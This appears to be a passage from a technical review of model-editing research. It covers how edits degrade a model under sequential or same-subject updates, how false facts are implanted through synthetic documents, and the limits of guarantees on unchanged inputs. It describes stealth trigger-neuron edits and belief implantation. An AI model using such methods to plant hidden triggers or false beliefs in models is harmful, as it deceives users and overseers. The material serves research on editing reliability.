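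NMKE slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On CounterFact, its locality fell from 0.86 after 10 edits to 0.38 after 2,000. Whether edits are made one at a time or in batches probably matters too. AlphaEdit kept a Neighborhood Score of 77.2 when Liu, Chen and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. That score is a more lenient measure, but the result suggests that 1,000 separate updates do more harm than ten large ones.

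### Several edits to one subject

A person who changes teams may also move to another country, so an editor may have to change several facts about one subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (NAACL 2025) used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. As the number per subject rose, edit success and paraphrase success fell, but Neighborhood Success (another name for the Neighborhood Score) and perplexity did not change.

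Edits to the same subject have almost identical keys (their cosine similarity was close to 1), so a later edit disturbs an earlier one. The researchers confirmed this by comparing sequences of edits, and found that the first edit did much worse when the last one had the same subject than when it had a different subject.

A second edit should leave the first edit's new fact unchanged. Neighborhood prompts are about other subjects, so they can't detect when a later edit overwrites an earlier one on the same subject, and a few overwritten facts hardly affect the perplexity of ordinary text. Random samples from CounterFact rarely include several edits to one subject, because the dataset has only 1.1 records per subject on average. Researchers built a benchmark with 4.9 per subject and tested six editors on three models. ROME, MEMIT and PMET lost much of their performance when all the edits shared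 a subject. The other three editors were barely affected, but they were also less successful at editing in general.

### The same 100 edits in three orders

The order of the edits can matter as much as their number. Hakimi and colleagues, whose method stops a model from reproducing memorized passages, edited OLMo-7B for 100 passages in a row without restoring the weights between edits. They then repeated this with the same passages in two other orders. The table shows the results with up to five updates per passage. The unedited model's perplexity was 16.59. The last three columns give changes in accuracy in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

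| Order | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.51 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Second | 107.65 | −24.5 | −7.5 | −20.0 |
| Third | 49.47 | −15.5 | −10.5 | −24.5 |

When Hakimi and colleagues edited the model for one passage at a time and restored the weights after each, accuracy on these tasks changed by less than 0.4 points. Perplexity had risen by an average of only 1.30 after 50 consecutive edits, but by 52.88 after 100, so a tester who stopped at 50 would have had little warning. The order of edits matters partly because the method chooses neurons based on the model's current weights, so earlier edits affect which weights later ones change.

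The second order raised perplexity most, but the third reduced accuracy on factual questions more. With up to 20 updates per passage, one order raised perplexity to 764 and cut accuracy on the factual questions from 63.5% to 36.5%. That perplexity is below the cutoff of 1,000 for collapse, though the two studies used different texts, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable.

REVS, the older method, was much steadier, with perplexity rising by 1.24 to 2.60 depending on the order of the passages. However, it left 26% of the passages recoverable on average, compared with 3.7% for the newer method. REVS made about 75 times as many updates per passage, but after 100 passages it had moved the weights only a quarter as far, so the number of updates is a poor estimate of the damage. The test covered only three orders of one set of passages, which is too few to tell how often a bad order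 occurs.

### Long passages and factual drift

Most tests of edited models check only the first few words of an answer. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) instead evaluates whole passages, though each model had received only one edit. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower that covers its city, country and architect, and another asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. A classifier then checks whether each passage supports or contradicts the edit and a list of facts that were true before it, such as the tower's completion in 1889. Rosati and colleagues call contradictions of those earlier facts "factual drift".

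ROME and MEMIT drifted much more than the other editors on GPT-J and Llama 2, although they often did best on short answers. In a smaller test, people scored passages from Llama 2 on a seven-point scale. They rated the unedited model's passages higher than those written after a ROME edit on almost every question except those about whether the text reflected the edit and stayed on topic. Scores on the long passages correlated weakly or not at all with the short-answer scores.

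Some of the drift may be reasonable. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, either the Champ de Mars is there too or the park no longer contains the tower, so some fact about the park has to change. The completion date is a cleaner test because moving the tower gives no reason to change it. The samples were also small. Human raters saw passages for 12 edits, and the automatic comparison covered 300.

### Facts taught through synthetic documents

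Another way to install a fact is to write thousands of documents in which it is true and train the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as the Llama 3 model in most editing studies. For each false fact, such as cakes baking at 450°F, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world where the fact holds, then 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that fit the description. This process specifies many consequences that a one-line edit request leaves out.

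The first risk they describe is that the new fact appears in replies to unrelated queries. A model trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned it too readily. To reduce this, they put a marker in front of every synthetic document, excluded the marker from the training loss, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The marker presumably helps the model associate the many documents about one topic with the marker instead of with text in general. The web pages serve as a protected sample, much as Wikipedia text did for Gangadhar and Stratos.

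A low rate of unwanted mentions is weaker evidence of specificity than an unchanged distribution of answers. A model could stop bringing up cake temperatures in conversations about tax law and still give wrong temperatures for bread. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies similar training, with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each false fact, but examines the model's internal representations instead of its replies. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text made those representations less biased toward the new fact. Both changes also affected how closely the model's answers matched the fact, so some of the gain in specificity may come with a weaker edit.

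## What can be proved about the inputs left unchanged

Tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. To draw conclusions about other inputs, researchers must argue either from a random sample to the population it was drawn from, or from the model's structure to all inputs of some kind. Both kinds of argument exist for some edits, but so far the strongest proofs work only on very small networks.

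### Two kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated region $R$:

$$f'(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

The region of inputs that a proof covers can be a list of 800 sentences, or all the vectors within a small distance of a prompt's embedding. If the proof is correct, even a user who searches the region for an exception won't find one. But the guarantee doesn't apply outside the region, and a prompt that differs from a listed sentence by one word may be outside it.

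A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution $D$, such as the questions users sent to a chatbot last month:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f'(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A guarantee that holds on average allows rare exceptions, so it doesn't determine what happens on any particular prompt. It also usually holds only with some level of confidence, because the average is estimated from a sample. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) likewise distinguishes earlier results that hold for a whole region from those that hold on average.

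Both definitions also work with looser notions of "unchanged", such as keeping the same top answer. There are too many inputs outside the scope of a factual edit to list, so a proof covering all of them would have to use the model's structure.

### What a thousand unchanged prompts prove

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently from $D$, runs the original and edited models on each, and gets the same top answer every time. If the edit changes the answer on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no change in 1,000 draws is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance is 5% when

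$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.0030$$

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the edit changes at most about 0.3% of answers, because a higher rate would have produced a sample with no changes less than 5% of the time. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses the same formula, $1-\eta^{1/n}$, for $n$ prompts and an accepted error probability $\eta$. Testing ten times as many prompts makes the bound about ten times smaller.

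The bound holds only for that distribution, and even there an edit can satisfy it while damaging the answers about one subject. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about the Louvre, and the edit to the Louvre's location makes every other answer about the museum wrong. The edit changes 0.01% of answers, far below the 0.3% limit. A sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no question about the Louvre.

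The prompts also have to be fresh, meaning that they weren't used to choose the editor. Suppose 20 editors each change 0.3% of answers, and a tester tries each on its own 1,000 prompts. Each editor has a 5% chance of showing no changes, so there is a 64% chance that at least one shows none. If the tester reports only that editor, the result no longer has 95% confidence. Eamaz and Soltanalian therefore require either a second sample or an extra allowance when the test prompts were also used to choose what to deploy.

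The formula needs a yes-or-no outcome for each prompt. KL divergence has no upper limit, so even a sample that shows no side effects can't bound the average divergence, because a single unseen prompt could have an enormous value. A tester who wants such a bound has to cap the measure first.

### Triggers that fire on the wrong prompts

An editor with a trigger seems to offer more than testing on a sample of inputs can, because its output is identical to the original model's whenever the trigger does not fire.

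GRACE and a related method, MELO, store a vector from one layer of the model for each edited prompt. When a new prompt arrives, they measure the distance between its vector and the stored ones, and apply the edit for the nearest one if it is within a threshold.

In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025), the distances between prompts depended more on shared words than on meaning. For example, the edited prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" is often closer to the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". When it is, any distance threshold high enough for the edit to apply to the paraphrase also makes it apply to the Portsmouth prompt.

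This probably explains part of the trade-off between locality and generalization that GRACE and SERAC showed on UniEdit. It also means that results for these editors depend heavily on the benchmark. CounterFact's unrelated prompts share a template with the edited prompt, so they can activate the trigger by mistake. In the version of zsRE that Rizwan and colleagues used, the unrelated prompts are ordinary search questions that share neither wording nor topic with the edit, so a trigger can easily stay inactive on all of them.

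Their remedy, PENME, adds a small two-layer network that maps the vectors into a new space. Training pulls each edited prompt towards its paraphrases and pushes unrelated prompts at least a set distance away. Each edit gets a threshold equal to the distance to its farthest training paraphrase plus a constant $\tau$.

A threshold fitted this way separates the training prompts but is not guaranteed to separate new ones. Rizwan and colleagues observed that unseen paraphrases tend to lie farther from the edit than the training paraphrases, and that unseen unrelated prompts tend to lie closer than the training ones. Both shifts make errors more likely. Adjusting the constant $\tau$ can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, and they chose its value by trying values from 0.05 to 0.20.

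### A bound on how often a trigger fires

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, proved a limit on misfires for a similar design. To correct a wrong answer, they turn one neuron into a detector for the prompt that caused it. The detector fires only when a prompt's internal vector, rescaled to a fixed length, points in almost the same direction as the stored one. It then adds a vector that makes the model give the corrected answer. A setting $\theta$, 0.005 in the experiments, controls how far a prompt's vector can be from the stored one and still fire the detector.

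The theorem limits the chance that a prompt drawn at random from $D$ fires the detector:

$$\Pr[\text{fires}] \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1+n)}, \qquad n = -1 - \log_2 \Pr\big[\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \ge 2\theta(\theta-2)\big]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the internal vectors of two prompts drawn independently from $D$, and $n$ is an intrinsic dimension. It is high when the vectors of two random prompts are rarely close together. For points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, $n$ equals $d$ when the threshold on the right is 0.

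The bound equals $\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the probability inside the logarithm, the chance that two random prompts lie too close together. If the detector fires on a share $p$ of prompts, it fires on both of two independent prompts with probability $p^2$. When it does, both prompts' vectors are close to the stored one, so they must be close to each other. Therefore $p^2$ can't exceed $q$, and $p$ can't exceed $\sqrt{q}$.

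The values of $n$ in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Intrinsic dimension $n$ | Bound on the chance of firing | Misfires per million prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 22,097 |
| 20 | 0.00069 | 691 |
| 30 | 0.000022 | 22 |

A tester has to estimate $n$ from data. Sutton and colleagues compared the layers of several models using 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, and found that the dimension was low in early layers and highest about halfway through. Even if none of the roughly 200 million pairs in a set of 20,000 prompts is too close, counting pairs supports an $n$ of at most about 26 and a bound no better than about 7 in 100,000.

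When $n$ is estimated on Wikipedia sentences, the theorem's bound applies only to Wikipedia sentences. Questions about the Louvre, or sentences built on the same template as the edited prompt, would have vectors much closer together, so their $n$ would be lower and the bound weaker. At $n=-1$ the bound is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the prompts on which Rizwan and colleagues found misfires. Their finding is relevant to this detector because a distance test like GRACE's is equivalent to it once the vectors have a fixed length, as Sutton and colleagues point out.

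The theorem also covers only whether the detector fires. The simplest version of the method overwrites an existing neuron, and losing that neuron can change other outputs even when the detector doesn't fire. In later layers, this loss caused most of the small rise in perplexity. Sutton and colleagues also built a version that adds a new block to the network and leaves the existing neurons unchanged. In both versions, the detector checks every token the model reads or writes, so it has hundreds of chances to fire during a long answer, but the bound covers only one check.

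In practice the detectors were very selective. Sutton and colleagues corrected 1,000 answers from each of two datasets, one at a time, and in middle and later layers virtually no other prompt in the same dataset triggered the detector. They deliberately gave up generalization for this selectivity. Each edit is meant to change the answer to one prompt, so a user who rewords the question will probably get the old answer.

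### Sampling the inputs while covering every edit

Eamaz and Soltanalian combine the two kinds of guarantee. They edit the output head, the last matrix in a language model, which gives each word in the vocabulary a score. Their edits flip the sign of some weights or set them to zero, to make the model smaller or to tolerate hardware faults. These edits don't install facts, but the same form of guarantee could apply to edits that do.

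A word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final vector. Flipping a weight therefore changes the score by at most twice the weight's size times the largest value that the corresponding number takes. Adding up these limits gives $L_w$, the most that the permitted edits can move the winning word's score, and $L_k$, the most they can move a competitor's. If the winner leads by $m_{wk}$ and

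$$L_w + L_k < m_{wk}$$

for every competitor, then no combination of the permitted edits can change the prediction. With a lead of 5.0 and limits of 1.2 and 1.5, for example, the winner keeps a lead of at least 2.3.

Eamaz and Soltanalian checked this condition for GPT-2 on a fixed list of 23,735 contexts. They found 50,623 weights whose signs could be flipped in any combination without changing any prediction on the list. This worst-case guarantee does not extend to new text.

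To bound the risk on new text, they first fixed a set of 27,550 weights in OLMoE, a larger model. They then drew 8,192 fresh passages and counted those on which some combination of sign flips could change a required prediction. There were 4 such passages at one precision setting for the model's memory of earlier text and 6 at another, which gives upper bounds on the risk of 0.217% and 0.260%. These are about four times the observed rates, mainly because a single confidence level of 98.33% has to cover all the bounds. A similar experiment on SmolLM2 gave bounds of 0.121% and 0.292%.

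The guarantee is worst-case over the edits and distributional over the text. Someone testing a factual edit could use the distributional part unchanged, by fixing the edit, drawing fresh prompts from a named distribution, counting the changed answers and reporting an upper bound along with the count. The worst-case part is harder to apply. Changes to the output head affect the scores directly, so the limits on those changes add up, but a change that ROME makes in an early layer passes through dozens of nonlinear layers before it reaches the scores.

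### Proofs for a list of protected sentences

According to *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers have repaired neural networks with proofs since about 2021, but mostly in small feed-forward networks or in the final layer of larger models. The paper's method changes the layer before the final one in BERT and DistilBERT, two older models that classify text. One task is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and the other is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each repair corrects between 47 and 108 misclassified examples.

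WARP describes the weight change by a list of numbers $\beta$ and looks for a small one that meets two sets of conditions:

$$\text{minimize } \frac{\rho}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \begin{cases} a_i \cdot \beta + \xi_i \ge 1.0 - g_i & \text{for each example to repair} \\ p_j \cdot \beta \ge 0.3 - g_j & \text{for each protected example} \end{cases}$$

The number $g$ is how far the label the model should give currently leads its closest rival, and it is negative if that label is behind. The vectors $a_i$ and $p_j$ measure how fast the leads change with $\beta$. After the repair, the correct label should lead by at least 1.0 on each repaired example, and the old label should lead by at least 0.3 on each protected one. The slack $\xi_i$ lets a single step fall short on a repair, with a penalty, and the method then takes another step. The constants $\rho$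 and $\lambda$ set the balance.

These conditions assume that the network's output changes linearly with $\beta$, which is only approximately true. Hsu and colleagues therefore recalculate the linear approximation at every step and check the real network at the end. On the review task, 798 of the 800 protected reviews had the required lead in DistilBERT and 786 in BERT. The remaining reviews still got the right label. All 200 protected examples in the second task met the condition.

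The preservation guarantee covers only those 800 reviews or 200 sentence pairs. It also compares the repaired model with a version that a short round of fine-tuning may already have changed, not with the model as downloaded. WARP also proves a guarantee for every point in a small ball around each repaired example's internal vector, but those balls surround inputs whose answers should change, so this guarantee adds nothing about the inputs whose answers should stay the same.

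Hsu and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 reviews that were not on the protected list, all of which it had classified correctly just before the repair. The table shows how many it still classified correctly afterward, by length of the protected list.

| Protected reviews | DistilBERT, other reviews still correct | BERT, other reviews still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 50.7% |
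| 200 | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| 400 | 86.5% | 89.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 95.5% |

With no protected reviews, accuracy is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the repair must have reversed nearly every answer. Protecting some reviews clearly helps others. But with 800 protected reviews, all of which kept their labels, the repair still broke 8.6% of the other reviews for DistilBERT and 7.3% for BERT. Tripling the number of protected reviews cut those losses by about half for DistilBERT and by over a third for BERT. AlphaEdit's protection of its Wikipedia sample also doesn't guarantee that other inputs stay unchanged, and even the sample is only approximately protected.

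### Proofs for every input in a region

Uddin and colleagues prove guarantees for continuous regions instead of lists. They train small networks on two simple tasks, such as deciding whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. They then edit each network to remove one skill and try to prove that it keeps the other everywhere in a region.

The exact method converts the network into a formula with exact fractions. A solver then either finds an input in the region on which the second skill fails or proves that there is none. This can take a lot of computation because of the network's ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The solver may have to consider both cases for each unit, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units.

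The largest transformer that the exact method handled has two attention heads, takes sequences of six tokens and uses internal vectors of eight numbers, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. The proof covers every possible sequence and any embedding noise of up to 0.0125 per number. The proof for a single-head version took 40 seconds without noise and 230 seconds with it. With internal vectors of 12 numbers, the solver exceeded its 300-second limit when noise was included.

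For a somewhat larger model, with two layers and vectors of 64 numbers, Uddin and colleagues calculated limits on how much each layer's output could change. Claims proved this way are always true, but the method may fail to prove some true claims. It showed that the second skill still worked with noise of up to 0.0079 in one of its two tests and 0.0098 in the other. A search for failures found them only at 0.05 and 0.1, so the true limits are in between.

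These balls of noise contain no other prompts, because replacing a single token in this model moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. For the larger transformer, a proof for the ball around one prompt therefore doesn't cover a prompt that differs by one word. The additional inputs it does cover, like the noisy points in EVK-Bench, are ones that nobody can type. This limit doesn't affect the smaller transformer, whose proof already covers every sequence.

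"Survives" is also a weaker condition than "unchanged". The proofs show only that the skill's output stays on the correct side of zero, so its value can still change. In the small transformer, the second skill survived the edit, but the most noise it could tolerate fell from 0.0344 to 0.0125.

Uddin and colleagues also proved that no finite set of fixed tests can replace such a proof. For any such set, they can build an edited network that passes every test but still has the skill it was meant to lose in a gap between two test points. In one example, the edited network passed a grid of 40,401 tests, and the solver then found an input in a band 0.0006 wide where the skill remained. The result concerns removing a skill, but the same construction would hide a change to a skill that an edit should preserve.

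Such gaps also arose without being designed in 3 of 160 normally trained networks with four or five inputs. In those three, two million random draws hit no surviving input, so by the formula used above for 1,000 prompts, the gap takes up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space with 95% confidence. These edits therefore meet a strong distributional guarantee even though the worst-case guarantee is false.

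In a network with a single hidden layer, if the edited neurons have zero weight in computing a second skill's output, the edit leaves that output unchanged for every input. This can be proved without sampling inputs or running a solver, but skills in language models are rarely separated so cleanly.

### Must a local edit fail to generalize?

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (May 2026), argues that perfect locality and perfect generalization can't coexist in a large language model, and that damage to Llama 2 7B becomes noticeable after only about 13 edits.

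Like ROME, the proof treats the edited layer as a linear memory that maps keys to values. It assumes that the keys are nearly orthogonal and that there are more than $d$ of them, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. With that many keys, the edited key is normally a weighted sum of the others, so, as in the toy layer, its value can't change unless some of theirs do. The proof's conclusion is correct for a memory of this kind.

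The thesis defines "generalization" more narrowly than most editing papers do. Its definition requires only that the layer return the new value for the one edited key, which is efficacy. The proof doesn't cover paraphrases, which would bring in several keys for one subject.

The proof's most important assumption is linearity. A program that compares each prompt with a stored sentence and answers "Rome" only on an exact match has perfect locality and perfect efficacy, because the comparison isn't linear. Trigger-based editors work the same way, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The misfires that Rizwan and colleagues found suggest that it is difficult to build a trigger that catches every paraphrase and nothing else, but they don't rule it out. Guo acknowledges that real models combine features in nonlinear ways and lists the nonlinear case as an open problem.

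The other assumptions also fit poorly. The estimate for Llama 2 uses $d = 4{,}096$ and about 2.1 features per dimension, or roughly 8,600 features. But ROME's keys in that model have 11,008 numbers, so 8,600 of them could all be independent. The model surely knows of more than 11,008 subjects, so some overlap is still likely, but the ratio would have to be measured on the keys that editors use. The keys are also not all nearly at right angles, since *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* found that edits to the same subject have almost identical keys.

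With Guo's numbers, the unavoidable disturbance to another fact averages about 0.9% of the edit's size. That rules out exact equality, but a disturbance this small changes an answer only if the answer's lead over the next most likely answer was already small.

The limit of 13 edits comes from adding up these disturbances, as though they all pointed in the same direction, until they reach a chosen tolerance. But the proof assumes the edits are independent, in which case their effects partly cancel. With the variance the proof gives for independent edits, the same tolerance allows roughly 85 edits.

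In Guo's experiments, Llama 2 7B retained only 58% of a set of 5,000 trivia facts after 50 ROME edits. Yet when Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary ROME edits to a Llama 2 model of the same size, its accuracy on Natural Questions barely fell. New correct answers may have hidden some losses there, but they could not plausibly have offset a loss of two-fifths. The two results are easier to reconcile if the damage depends heavily on which facts the editor changes, as it did in Yang and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and hard edits. In that case, the size of the model alone doesn't determine how many edits are safe.
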